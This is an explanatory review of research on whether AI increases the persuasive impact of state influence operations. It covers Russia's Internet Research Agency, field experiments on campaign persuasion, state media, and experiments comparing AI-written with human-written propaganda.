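# How much AI adds to influence operations, given how little past operations changed

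## What is an influence operation, and what would "uplift" from AI mean?

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort by a state or its agents to shape what a target public believes, discusses or does. The practice is older than the internet. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union spread the story that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory. Most recent research concerns social media, where an operator abroad can pass for a local. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta and Twitter removed well over a hundred operations from dozens of countries between 2016 and the start of 2023. Some targeted the operator's own citizens. For example, a campaign supporting the Tanzanian government filed false copyright complaints against activists' Twitter accounts.

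Usage of the term varies. Alicia Wanless and James Pamment, in a literature review summarised by the Carnegie Endowment (2019), found no common terminology across industry, government and media. Goldstein and colleagues count any covert or deceptive attempt to influence a target audience's opinions, whoever makes it and whether the message is true or false. Armed forces also use the term for their own work. In a study for the US Army, the research institute RAND (2009) examined how to plan, execute and assess influence operations against foreign audiences.

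Operators have different aims. Some want votes for or against a candidate. Others want to change attitudes, for instance by making their own government look good, or a rival look bad, to people in a third country. Some try to distract people from an awkward story by flooding the discussion with alternative theories or irrelevant material, which can work without persuading anyone. Others try to spread distrust, since people who suspect that any post might be fake may come to doubt the real ones too. Operators can also put pressure on officials by staging protests or faking the letters and comments that public bodies use to judge what citizens want.

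The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg company funded by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin. It had hundreds of employees and departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation and finance, according to *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies*, the Justice Department's announcement of a 2018 indictment. In 2014 the company set up a "translator project" aimed at Americans, and by July 2016 more than 80 people worked on it. They posed as American activists, used servers in the United States to hide their location, and recruited real Americans to hold rallies. After the 2016 election they organised rallies for and against Donald Trump in New York on the same day. The indictment contains no allegation that any of this altered the election result.

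In its Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*|

The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2019 report counted over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets by Russia's Internet Research Agency. The agency's costs ran to about $1.25 million a month, but it spent only about $100,000 on advertisements over two years. The monthly figure probably overstates the American effort. According to the Justice Department, the wider programme, Project Lakhta, had a proposed budget of over $35 million for the 30 months from January 2016, and only part of that went on the United States. The committee concluded that the agency worked to help Trump and harm Hillary Clinton. However, most of its material concerned divisive issues such as race, immigration and gun rights, and its activity rose after election day.

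### Receiving a message and accepting it

An influence operation can post ten million tweets and persuade nobody if nobody reads them. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people must receive a message, meaning encounter and understand it, before they can accept or reject it. Reception rises with a person's interest in politics and with the intensity of the message. Acceptance depends on whether the message fits the person's existing values, and Zaller held that well-informed people are better at spotting a message that does not fit. The people most likely to receive a message may therefore also be the hardest to persuade.

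That last claim is disputed. *The RAS Model* (Dobrzynska and Blais, 2005) tested the theory on Canada's 1988 election, which parties fought over free trade with the United States. The theory's prediction about reception held, since 65% of the most politically aware third of voters knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But awareness did not strengthen the link between people's values and their opinion on the trade agreement. The arithmetic below relies only on the division into two steps, which this result does not contradict.

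Zaller (1992), in *Basic processes of "attitude change"*, also defines attitude change strictly, as a lasting shift in how a person is likely to answer a question, so a change that fades within days hardly qualifies. Even a lasting change may not decide how someone votes. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, defends the core of the model but cites evidence that people adopt their party leaders' positions in surveys and then give those positions little weight when they vote.

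### Counting the people moved

Put together, these steps give a simple formula:

**people moved = target population × reach × effect per person × persistence**

Reach is the share of the target population that sees and attends to a message. Effect per person is the average change among those people, compared with similar people who did not get the message. Persistence is the share of that change that remains at a later date, such as election day.

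Suppose a state targets 10 million voters and reaches 1% of them, or 100,000 people. If the message raises support for a candidate by 5 percentage points (pp) among those people, the candidate gains 5,000 supporters. If 40% of the effect lasts until the election, the candidate gains 2,000 votes, or 0.02% of the voters targeted. Doubling the effect per person would raise that to 4,000 votes, while reaching ten times as many people instead would raise it to 20,000.

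Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total, but some can grow more than others. In this example, persistence can grow at most two and a half times, from 40% to 100%. The effect could in principle grow twentyfold, but only if the message persuaded everyone it reached. Reach could grow a hundredfold.

Social media companies and researchers often publish potential exposure, the number of people whose feeds carried at least one post, which is not the same as reach. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimate that at least 32 million American Twitter users were potentially exposed to the agency's posts in the eight months before the 2016 election. Facebook's figure for Russian state-sponsored content was 126 million users over two years. Neither number measures how many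 people read the posts.

The effect also has to be measured among the people the operation reaches. An estimate from undecided voters will mislead if the operation's audience is committed partisans. An average shift of 5 points on a 0–100 agreement scale could mean that everyone moved a little and nobody crossed the middle, so it can't be read as 5% of people changing sides.

### What AI could add

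Marginal uplift is what an operation achieves with AI, minus what the same actor would have achieved without it on the same budget. If the operation above moves 2,000 votes without AI and 2,600 with it, the uplift is 600. A study that compared the AI version with no operation at all would measure an effect of 2,600, which is easy to mistake for the uplift.

AI could lower the cost of producing content, but this would persuade more people only if the operator spent the savings on something else, such as distribution. Suppose production takes 20% of the budget, distribution takes the rest, and reach grows in proportion to spending on distribution. If AI makes production free and the savings go to distribution, reach rises from 1% to 1.25%, and the operation moves 2,500 votes instead of 2,000. If production takes 80% of the budget instead, reach grows fivefold and the operation moves 10,000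 votes.

Which case is closer to the truth depends on the operation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. At the IRA, wages paid for distribution as well as text, because the staff who wrote posts also ran accounts and built audiences. Its advertising budget therefore understates what it spent on distribution. Advertisements made up only about 3% of the cost of its American work, even if that work took only a tenth of its monthly costs. A language model can replace the writing more easily than the work of building an audience.

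AI could also raise the effect per person. Goldstein and colleagues expected language models to help propagandists who lack the language or cultural knowledge of their targets, and to make one-on-one conversations possible at scale. The uplift depends on how persuasive the alternatives without AI are. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Americans either talk with a chatbot about immigration or watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the case. Both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, so the chatbot had a large effect but close to zero uplift over the video.

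Finally, AI could help operations reach more people. Investigators have often caught operations because many accounts pasted the same text. A model can word every post differently, so accounts may survive longer and gather more followers. Operations could also reach people through a chatbot, if people choose to talk to it.

Cheaper tools may also lead some governments to run influence operations when they would otherwise have run none. A comparison at equal budgets misses this effect, because those governments would have spent nothing without the tools. This would increase the number of operations, which is separate from how much each one achieves.

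### Reading a measured effect

To measure a message's effect, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In a randomised experiment, they assign people by chance either to receive the message or to a control group that does not. Chen and colleagues showed their control group a placebo, a video unrelated to immigration, so that taking part in the study could not by itself explain the difference between the groups. They ran a survey experiment, in which recruited participants see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. In a field experiment, people encounter the message in ordinary life and may ignore it.

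Effects usually shrink between the two settings, and researchers call the fraction they expect to remain a deflator. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement, the answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. How long effects last is also uncertain. At the follow-up five weeks later, the 13 pp effect on the tuition question had fallen to about 5 pp, roughly 38% of its original size. On an index that averaged three immigration questions, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained.

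Any estimate from a sample also has some error that depends on who happened to be in the sample. A confidence interval expresses that error as a range. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The chatbot moved the immigration index by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.42. The interval is well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the change.

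When the interval includes zero, researchers report that they detected no effect, which is weaker than showing there was none. Eady and colleagues linked survey answers from 1,496 Americans to their Twitter feeds and estimated that exposure to the IRA's posts changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78. Large effects are hard to reconcile with that range, but it allows small ones, up to 78,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. The operation in the worked example moved 2,000 votes, and a study of this precision could not have distinguished that from no effect. The study was also observational, not randomized, so people who saw many of the posts may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

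A null result is more informative when researchers test which effect sizes the data rule out, a method called equivalence testing. Eady and colleagues ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are) on 17 of 18 measures of issue positions and perceived polarisation.

### Weak operations, persuasive machines

Studies of past state operations have mostly found little or no change in attitudes and votes, while experiments with AI have found considerable change. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants and 707 political issues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the effect as 12 percentage points. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites several earlier experiments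 with effects on attitudes of 10 percentage points or more. Evidence of comparable effects outside the laboratory remains limited.

The two kinds of study measure different parts of the formula. An experiment with paid participants sets reach at 100% and mostly measures effect per person. A study of a real operation measures the product of all the factors, across a population in which most people may have seen nothing. If the effect per person in the worked example is 12 pp instead of 5 pp, the operation moves 4,800 people out of 10 million, or 0.048 pp, which is about a sixteenth of the upper limit in the Twitter study. With the same conversation and a reach of 50%, it would move 240,000 people.

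## How much did past state campaigns change attitudes and votes?

Few researchers have measured whether a covert state campaign changed anyone's mind, and most of the evidence concerns the Internet Research Agency's posts on Twitter. The most direct study is by Eady and colleagues, because their data cover the 2016 election. The polling firm YouGov interviewed the same 1,496 Americans in April and late October 2016, then asked after election day whether and how they had voted. All of them had shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect the posts of every account each person followed, 1.2 billion in total, and identify those that Twitter later attributed to Russia.

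About 63% of the respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds during the eight months before the election. In the last month, the average was about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median that month was zero, so the average overstates what a typical user could have seen. One per cent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to posts from news media and politicians was much less concentrated, with the top 1% accounting for between 24% and 37%.

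Few people followed the Russian accounts directly. By election day, 75–80% of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users the respondents followed. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the posts mainly reached people who already favoured Trump.

### What the Twitter studies found

To estimate the effect on votes, Eady and colleagues compared each person's preference between Trump and Clinton in April with their vote in November. They checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved further towards Trump. This produced the estimate given earlier, a change of −0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote. A broader measure, which also counted Clinton supporters who stayed at home or chose a third party, gave −0.4. They also asked about eight policy issues, including a wall on the Mexican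 border and tariffs on China, and found no shift towards Trump's positions.

If the study's assumptions hold, the 90% interval excludes a gain for Trump of more than 0.78 points among Twitter users. About 21% of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If the posts had no effect on anyone else, the upper limit across all adults is about 0.16 points, or 16,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. The earlier limit of 78,000 would apply if every voter used Twitter.

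Those assumptions are strong because nobody assigned the posts at random. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of fixed traits, such as long-standing party loyalty, but not of anything else that changed between April and November and affected heavy users of political Twitter more than others. Republicans who already preferred Trump in April also had no room to move towards him on this measure. They received most of the posts, so the study provides little evidence of how the same posts would have affected undecided voters.

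In *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets*, Joshua Tucker, a co-author of the study, told Hendrix (2023) that the exposure figures are also an upper limit, since someone who follows thousands of accounts and rarely logs in will miss most posts. This matters less for estimating the campaign's total effect than for estimating the effect of reading a post. Tucker also stressed that the results apply only to Twitter. The study did not cover Facebook or Instagram, or the hacking and leaking of Democratic emails.

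In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (2019), Bail, Guay and colleagues had earlier found no effect in a different period. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Using a list of 4,256 of the agency's accounts, they identified 44 people who had first interacted with one between the two surveys. Interactions ranged from retweeting a Russian post to following someone who mentioned a Russian account.

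The researchers compared these 44 people with 1,106 who had no such contact. They measured two kinds of hostility towards the other party, two measures of ideology, the number of political accounts each person followed, and the share of those accounts on the person's own side. None of the six changed detectably. However, with only 44 people in one group, the standard error is roughly 0.15 standard deviations before any statistical adjustment, so the comparison would probably miss an effect smaller than 0.3 standard deviations.

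A second test covered February 2016 to April 2018 and included 213 people who had interacted with the accounts. It also found no effect, even among the 67 people with three or more interactions, but it measured only how liberal or conservative people called themselves. The study did not measure votes and left out independents. By late 2017 Twitter had suspended many of the Russian accounts, which cut the number active each day from about 300 to 100.

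### Studies that did find an effect

The strongest contrary evidence concerns turnout. In *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) persuaded about 13,500 Americans to install a tool that recorded the ads they saw during the last six weeks of the 2016 campaign, then checked state records to see whether they had voted. The researchers identified 59,771 ad impressions on Facebook as voter suppression. Some of these ads called for an election boycott or gave false information about voting. Others promoted third-party candidates or attacked a candidate the viewer would normally support.

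The researchers compared people who saw such an advertisement with people who did not, weighting the two groups to match on 35 characteristics. They estimated that turnout was 65.89% among those who saw one and 67.75% among those who did not, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. Among non-White voters in battleground-state counties where minorities form the majority, the estimated difference was 17.3 points.

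The study improves on the Twitter research by recording what appeared on people's screens and checking turnout in official records. But it is also observational, and advertisers may have targeted people who were unlikely to vote for reasons that the 35 characteristics do not capture. The result also depends on the comparison group. The difference was not statistically significant when Kim and colleagues compared the exposed group with people who had seen only other political advertisements, or with people who had seen none.

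The subgroup estimate looks too large. In a randomised trial in North Carolina in 2016, a door-to-door canvass raised turnout by nearly two points, more than canvassing usually does. It would be surprising if Facebook advertisements had almost nine times the effect of a doorstep conversation, and Kim and colleagues note that their estimates for some subgroups are imprecise. They also calculate that the average effect amounts to 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86% of about 250 million people, so the calculation only works if practically every American adult saw one of the advertisements.

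The study sampled advertisements from groups that had not reported their campaign spending to the federal authorities. Only some of these advertisements were Russian, so the study does not estimate what Russia achieved. It is a reason to take seriously targeted attempts to discourage voting, but it does not overturn the findings of studies on persuasion, which measured a different outcome.

Two other results are correlations. Kim and colleagues cite an analysis by Ruck and colleagues in which every 25,000 additional retweets of the agency's posts predicted a rise of about one per cent in Trump's polls. Good news for Trump could have caused both, by raising his polls and giving people more reason to share posts praising him. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper which found that Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and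 in what tone, after the agency's bots contacted them. Its authors also describe that finding as correlational.

### Did the leaked emails matter more than the trolls?

In 2016, WikiLeaks published emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee and from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. In *Cyberwar* (2018), the communication scholar Kathleen Hall Jamieson argues that these leaks and the trolls' posts together probably helped elect Trump.

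Jamieson's argument rests on news coverage of the leaked emails, so it does not require voters to have read anything written in St. Petersburg. Journalists reported on the emails through October, and moderators based questions in the second and third presidential debates on leaked passages from Clinton's paid speeches. Survey respondents who watched those debates were more likely to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private. The material reached tens of millions of people through news organisations they already trusted, whereas the typical Twitter user had no Russian posts to see in the final month of the campaign.

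The effect of this coverage is hard to measure, mainly because the whole country received it, which leaves no control group. Comparing debate viewers with non-viewers doesn't solve the problem, because people who choose to watch differ from those who don't. WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails on 7 October, the same day the *Washington Post* released a recording of Trump boasting about groping women, and Clinton's lead in national polls widened over the following week or so. On 28 October the FBI's director announced that the bureau was examining more emails connected to its investigation of Clinton. Any later fall in her support could reflect that announcement, the leaks, or Republicans returning to Trump.

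Evidence from campaign experiments also makes a large effect in the last month less likely, since voters rarely change their choice of president so late. But those experiments tested mail, advertisements and conversations, not weeks of news coverage. The null result on Twitter does not count against Jamieson's argument about the leaks either, as Tucker told Hendrix. It remains unknown whether the leaks changed enough votes to matter. Their effect on public discussion, which is a separate question from persuasion, is easier to document.

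### State television and state media

Some research on openly state-run media has found substantial persuasive effects. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas studied Russian television in Ukraine during the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections. Some Ukrainian communities could receive the analogue signal from across the border and others nearby could not, for reasons such as terrain that had little to do with politics. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared these communities and estimated that Russian television substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates.

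The broadcasts had the largest effect on viewers who already held strong pro-Russian views. They were much less effective among viewers with strong pro-Western views, and to some degree even pushed them the other way. The broadcasts are the best evidence that a foreign state's messages have changed votes, because people watched them at home and the outcome was a real election.

Two survey experiments tested attitudes. Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, in *Questioning More* (2021), showed Americans material from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. It made them 10 to 20 percentage points more likely to support the United States giving up its role as a cooperative global leader. The effect appeared among supporters of both parties and persisted when the researchers disclosed that the Russian government funds RT. But the material did not change opinions about American domestic politics or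 the Russian government.

*Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" is Superior*, by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues, describes an experiment with about 6,000 people in 19 countries. Participants watched messages from the Chinese government, the American government or both. The Chinese messages strengthened the belief that the Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. They also moved the median participant from slightly preferring the American political model to slightly preferring the Chinese one.

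These results are compatible with the findings on troll posts because the conditions were different. A television channel can hold a viewer's attention for hours a day over many years, while a troll's post competes with more than a hundred others in the same feed. The two survey experiments show how state media can affect its audience, but they don't show that RT or China's broadcasters have a large audience.

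The subjects differed too. Most Americans have thought little about their country's role in the world order, and most people outside China have little direct experience of its political system. Party loyalty doesn't decide people's views on either subject the way it decides a choice between Trump and Clinton. RT changed opinions about America's role in the world order but not about domestic politics, the subject of most of the Internet Research Agency's posts.

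### What domestic campaigns achieve

An operator posing as an American activist is trying to do much the same thing as an American campaign, usually with less money and less knowledge of the voters. Domestic campaigns are therefore a useful but imperfect benchmark, since a covert operator can lie more freely about who is speaking.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments and similar studies with nine of their own. The campaigns sought votes through mail, telephone calls, television, online advertising and home visits. For contact within two months of a general election, the average effect in the existing studies was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55. On that estimate, a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or about one in 175 at the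 optimistic end of the range.

Their own experiments tested face-to-face conversation, which they expected to work best. Canvassers from Working America, a labour organisation, asked voters which issue mattered most to them and then explained the candidates' records on it. They talked to a control group at the door about something else. Adding these studies to the earlier ones on personal contact gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

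Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested television-style advertisements in a survey where nobody could skip them. Over 29 weeks in 2016, they randomly assigned 34,000 people to watch presidential campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. Across 59 experiments with 49 political advertisements, the average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Candidates' favourability moved by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Survey experiments like this usually give large estimates, and more than 90% of those who watched a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, so the small effects cannot be due to people ignoring the message.

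Field trials of digital advertising have also found little average effect. In 2020 the progressive organisation Acronym spent $8.9 million on advertisements against Trump and for Biden, in a trial covering two million persuadable voters in five battleground states. The advertisements ran on social media for eight months without detectably changing average turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, though the second estimate was no larger than its standard error. *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* reports much stronger effects on early voting than on election-day voting. Because American ballots are secret, researchers could not directly observe whether anyone changed sides.

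Platform companies can run a different kind of test by removing messages from users' feeds. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, run with Meta, that removed every political advertisement for some users during the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. It had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Because the experiment removed advertisements from all campaigns, it could detect effects that build up over many messages. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political advertisements a week.

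Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout or votes. The intervals for turnout exclude changes above about 0.7 percentage points. (The article prints this limit as 0.0069 percentage points, but that must be a proportion, because a sample of this size could not measure so small a change.) For votes, the main comparisons exclude a shift equivalent to more than about 1.4% of people switching between Trump and Biden. In one comparison, Trump's vote appeared to rise when the researchers removed only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own data. It did not rise when they removed all political advertisements, and the apparent rise was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

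This trial is limited partly by how the campaigns used Facebook. They showed most ads to their own supporters, and only 26% of the presidential ads aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations. Allcott and colleagues also could not rule out a gain of up to 30 net votes per $1,000, which a campaign would gladly pay for, since one estimate for television is about six.

In other trials from the same collaboration, researchers replaced Facebook's and Instagram's algorithmic ranking with a chronological feed, removed reshared posts from Facebook, or reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources. People saw noticeably different material for about three months, but their political attitudes did not become detectably more or less polarised. In another trial, the researchers paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook may have slightly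 reduced support for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Why persuasion is usually weak

Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects to party loyalty and to what voters already know. A campaign can persuade people by telling them something new or by making them think about something they already knew. Shortly before a general election, voters have heard about the candidates in the news for months and remember most of the information they care about, so another leaflet repeats what they know. Rival campaigns and the media have also raised competing considerations by then, so it is hard for the point of any one message to stand out.

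Party loyalty leaves few people open to a new argument. Americans' views on issues increasingly match those of their party, and few voters agree with one party on some important questions and with the other on the rest. A voter who learns more about a candidate's positions therefore usually finds another reason to support the candidate they already preferred.

The experiments rule out several other explanations for the small effects. Canvassers had little effect even when they spoke to voters in person, so the problem was not that voters never received the messages. Rival campaigns could not have canceled out the effect by responding only to voters in the treatment group, because individual voters were assigned by chance and rivals did not know who was in it. Working America's canvassers had also shown that they could persuade voters when they raised support for their candidate by about 11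 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor.

An average near zero could also hide large effects in opposite directions. Coppock and colleagues compared effects across Democrats, Republicans and independents, between attack and positive advertisements, and between battleground states and the rest, and found little variation. This weakens the idea that an operator only needs to find the right audience, although they tested professional advertisements about famous candidates, not messages written for individual viewers.

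### When effects are larger

Campaigns had larger estimated effects when party labels could not help voters choose. In Kalla and Broockman's analysis, the average effect was 3.2 points in ballot measures, where no party label appears beside the options. It was 4.5 points in primaries, where the candidates belong to the same party, although the interval ran from −1.4 to 10.4. In one of their own experiments, canvassers in North Carolina ended their visits by leaving leaflets about two races in the same election, one for governor and a nonpartisan one for the state's Supreme Court. The estimated effect was 0.18 standard deviations in the court race and 0.07 in the governor's race, and only the court result was statistically significant.

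People's views on unfamiliar policy questions also seem easier to change. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the video about immigrants' college tuition had a 13-point effect. That is almost 20 times the average effect of a presidential advertisement on vote choice in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, which also measured responses immediately after a video. The samples and questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the choice of subject matters a great deal. This advantage may disappear in the field. Eady and colleagues cite a large trial in which televised advertisements about immigration and LGBTQ issues moved people's positions by only about 0.01 standard deviations.

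Early contact can also persuade people, but the effect tends to fade. In August 2016, Working America's canvassers increased support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 6 percentage points. By election day, the researchers could detect no difference among the same voters. In an earlier trial, television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support months before the election, but the gain vanished within a week. A campaign that measured support only right away would have greatly overestimated the votes it won.

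There is less evidence on timing than on party labels. Kalla and Broockman found only four studies that let them follow the same tactic from early in a campaign until its end. Coppock and colleagues showed some advertisements in several weeks and found them about equally effective each time. But participants answered questions right after watching, so the experiments did not test how long the effects would last.

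Campaigns can do better by experimenting first and using the results to choose their targets. In one state, Working America used early trials to find persuadable groups, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that this produced 5.6 additional votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. The estimate comes from comparing voters before and after contact, which is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The strategy also requires thousands of interviews with voters, and it did not find persuadable groups in every election.

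### How far the null results extend

Most of these studies concern American general elections, often in the final weeks, when persuasion is hardest. A state that tries to influence a foreign referendum, a local election or opinion about a distant war may face less resistance. The setting may matter a lot. In a trial during Mexico's 2018 municipal elections, Facebook advertisements about incumbents' performance won an estimated 23 votes per thousand views. Allcott and colleagues report corresponding estimates of between 0.35 and 0.93 for the 2020 American presidential election. The Mexican estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 14, and the advertisements gave voters information about their own local government that they might not have found elsewhere.

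The platforms have also changed since this research was done. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that researchers cannot repeat the Meta experiments, because Facebook and Instagram already work very differently than in 2020. Instagram, for example, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021 to compete with TikTok. In 2016, a Russian post usually reached an American because someone that person followed had retweeted it. A feed that recommends posts from strangers can show the post without a retweet, so the concentration that Eady and colleagues measured on Twitter may not hold for a campaign run today.

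## Is propaganda written by AI more persuasive than propaganda written by people?

Most influence operations distribute static messages, meaning posts, articles and images that do not respond to the reader. The experiments below all tested text, so their results may not apply to AI-made images and video.

In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, with real covert propaganda. They took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to Iranian or Russian campaigns that probably had links to the state. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two giving its main point, along with three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three new articles on the same topic.

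In December 2021 the researchers surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each person read articles on two of the six topics and, as a control, answered questions about the other four without reading anything. Respondents said whether they agreed with each article's main claim, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Without reading an article, 24.4% agreed with the main claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading a GPT-3 article.

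These effects are far larger than those of campaign advertisements, probably because few Americans had firm views on such claims and respondents answered right after reading an article that asserted them.

With human help, GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as the original propaganda. Two of its 18 articles failed to make the intended claim, and without them agreement rose to 45.6%, not significantly different from the original's 47.4%. Improving the English of the prompt instead raised agreement to 46.4%. Using the better prompt and keeping only the best of the three articles on each topic raised it to 52.7%, above the original.

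That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best articles using results from the same survey. An article can score highest of three partly by luck, and a propagandist would need to run a survey to identify it.

### Persuasion and uplift

GPT-3's unedited articles raised agreement by 19.1 percentage points compared with no article, which shows that they were persuasive. Uplift is measured against human-written articles, and agreement was 3.9 points lower with GPT-3's articles than with the original propaganda. An operation that replaced its writers with the unedited model would have persuaded slightly fewer of its readers.

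In late 2022, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to read a message on an ordinary policy question by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, one by another survey participant, or a neutral text on a subject such as the history of skiing (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). One experiment concerned a public smoking ban and another a ban on assault weapons.

The table shows the results of both studies. The GPT-3 rows give the change in the percentage of people who agreed, and the policy rows give points on a 0–100 scale of support.

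| Experiment | AI text against control | Human text against control | AI text against human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 propaganda, unedited | +19.1 | +23.0 | −3.9 |
| GPT-3 propaganda, better prompt | +22.0 | +23.0 | −1.0 |
| Smoking ban | +3.62 | +3.36 | +0.26 |
| Assault weapons ban | +1.81 | +2.35 | −0.52 |

(Bai and colleagues estimated the last column separately, so it can differ slightly from a simple subtraction.)

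In every row, the AI and human texts both persuaded people, by about the same amount. But the policy experiments do not prove that the two were equally persuasive. For the smoking ban, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.60 to 2.12 points, and a gain of 2 points would be large compared with the total effect of 3.6. Human selection may also have made the AI messages more persuasive. When another participant chose the best of five AI messages, support rose by 0.94 points more than with an unselected AI message, although the interval just included zero.

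The result also depends on who wrote the human text. Bai and colleagues used messages by ordinary people, while Goldstein and colleagues used articles by real propagandists, which contained typos and grammatical errors. Readers rated GPT-3's articles as at least as well written as the originals, and were at least as likely to think the author was a native English speaker. An operation whose staff write poor English therefore has more to gain from AI than one that can hire good local writers.

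### Larger and newer models

GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these experiments could understate what AI can do now. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. The researchers used 24 models, from one with 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the leading models of early 2024. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, including foreign aid and assisted suicide. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read one AI message, one human message or nothing, and asked for their views on the issue.

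A model of average size moved attitudes by 5.77 percentage points. Larger models did better, but with sharply diminishing returns. The researchers assumed that the largest models had 300 billion parameters, since their true size was not public. On the best-fitting curve, a model ten times larger would be less than one point more persuasive, and a model a hundred times larger would be only 1.25 points more persuasive.

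None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which earlier research had found effective. However, only about 1,300 people read a human message, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

The researchers also looked for features of the text that might explain why larger models did better. The only significant predictor of a model's persuasiveness was whether its messages were readable, on topic and on the correct side of the issue. Length and the amount of emotional or moral language did not predict it. Smaller models failed to produce such messages more often, as GPT-3 had in two of its 18 articles, while the strongest models already had perfect scores. If this is why larger models did better, they have little more to gain from it. The explanation is tentative because the researchers did not vary this feature at random.

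Developers can also improve models without making them larger. The preprint *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) notes that the study did not train any model to persuade, and that one trained for that might do better.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, reach somewhat different conclusions. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) included only experiments that directly compared AI with human persuaders. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.048 to 0.093). If answers on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, AI's advantage would be half a point, and the upper end of the interval would be about 2.3 points.

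The seven studies include the GPT-3 propaganda experiment and the one by Bai and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation of their results. Also, five of the 12 comparisons involved conversations. The results varied more between studies than chance would explain, but 12 comparisons are too few to establish why.

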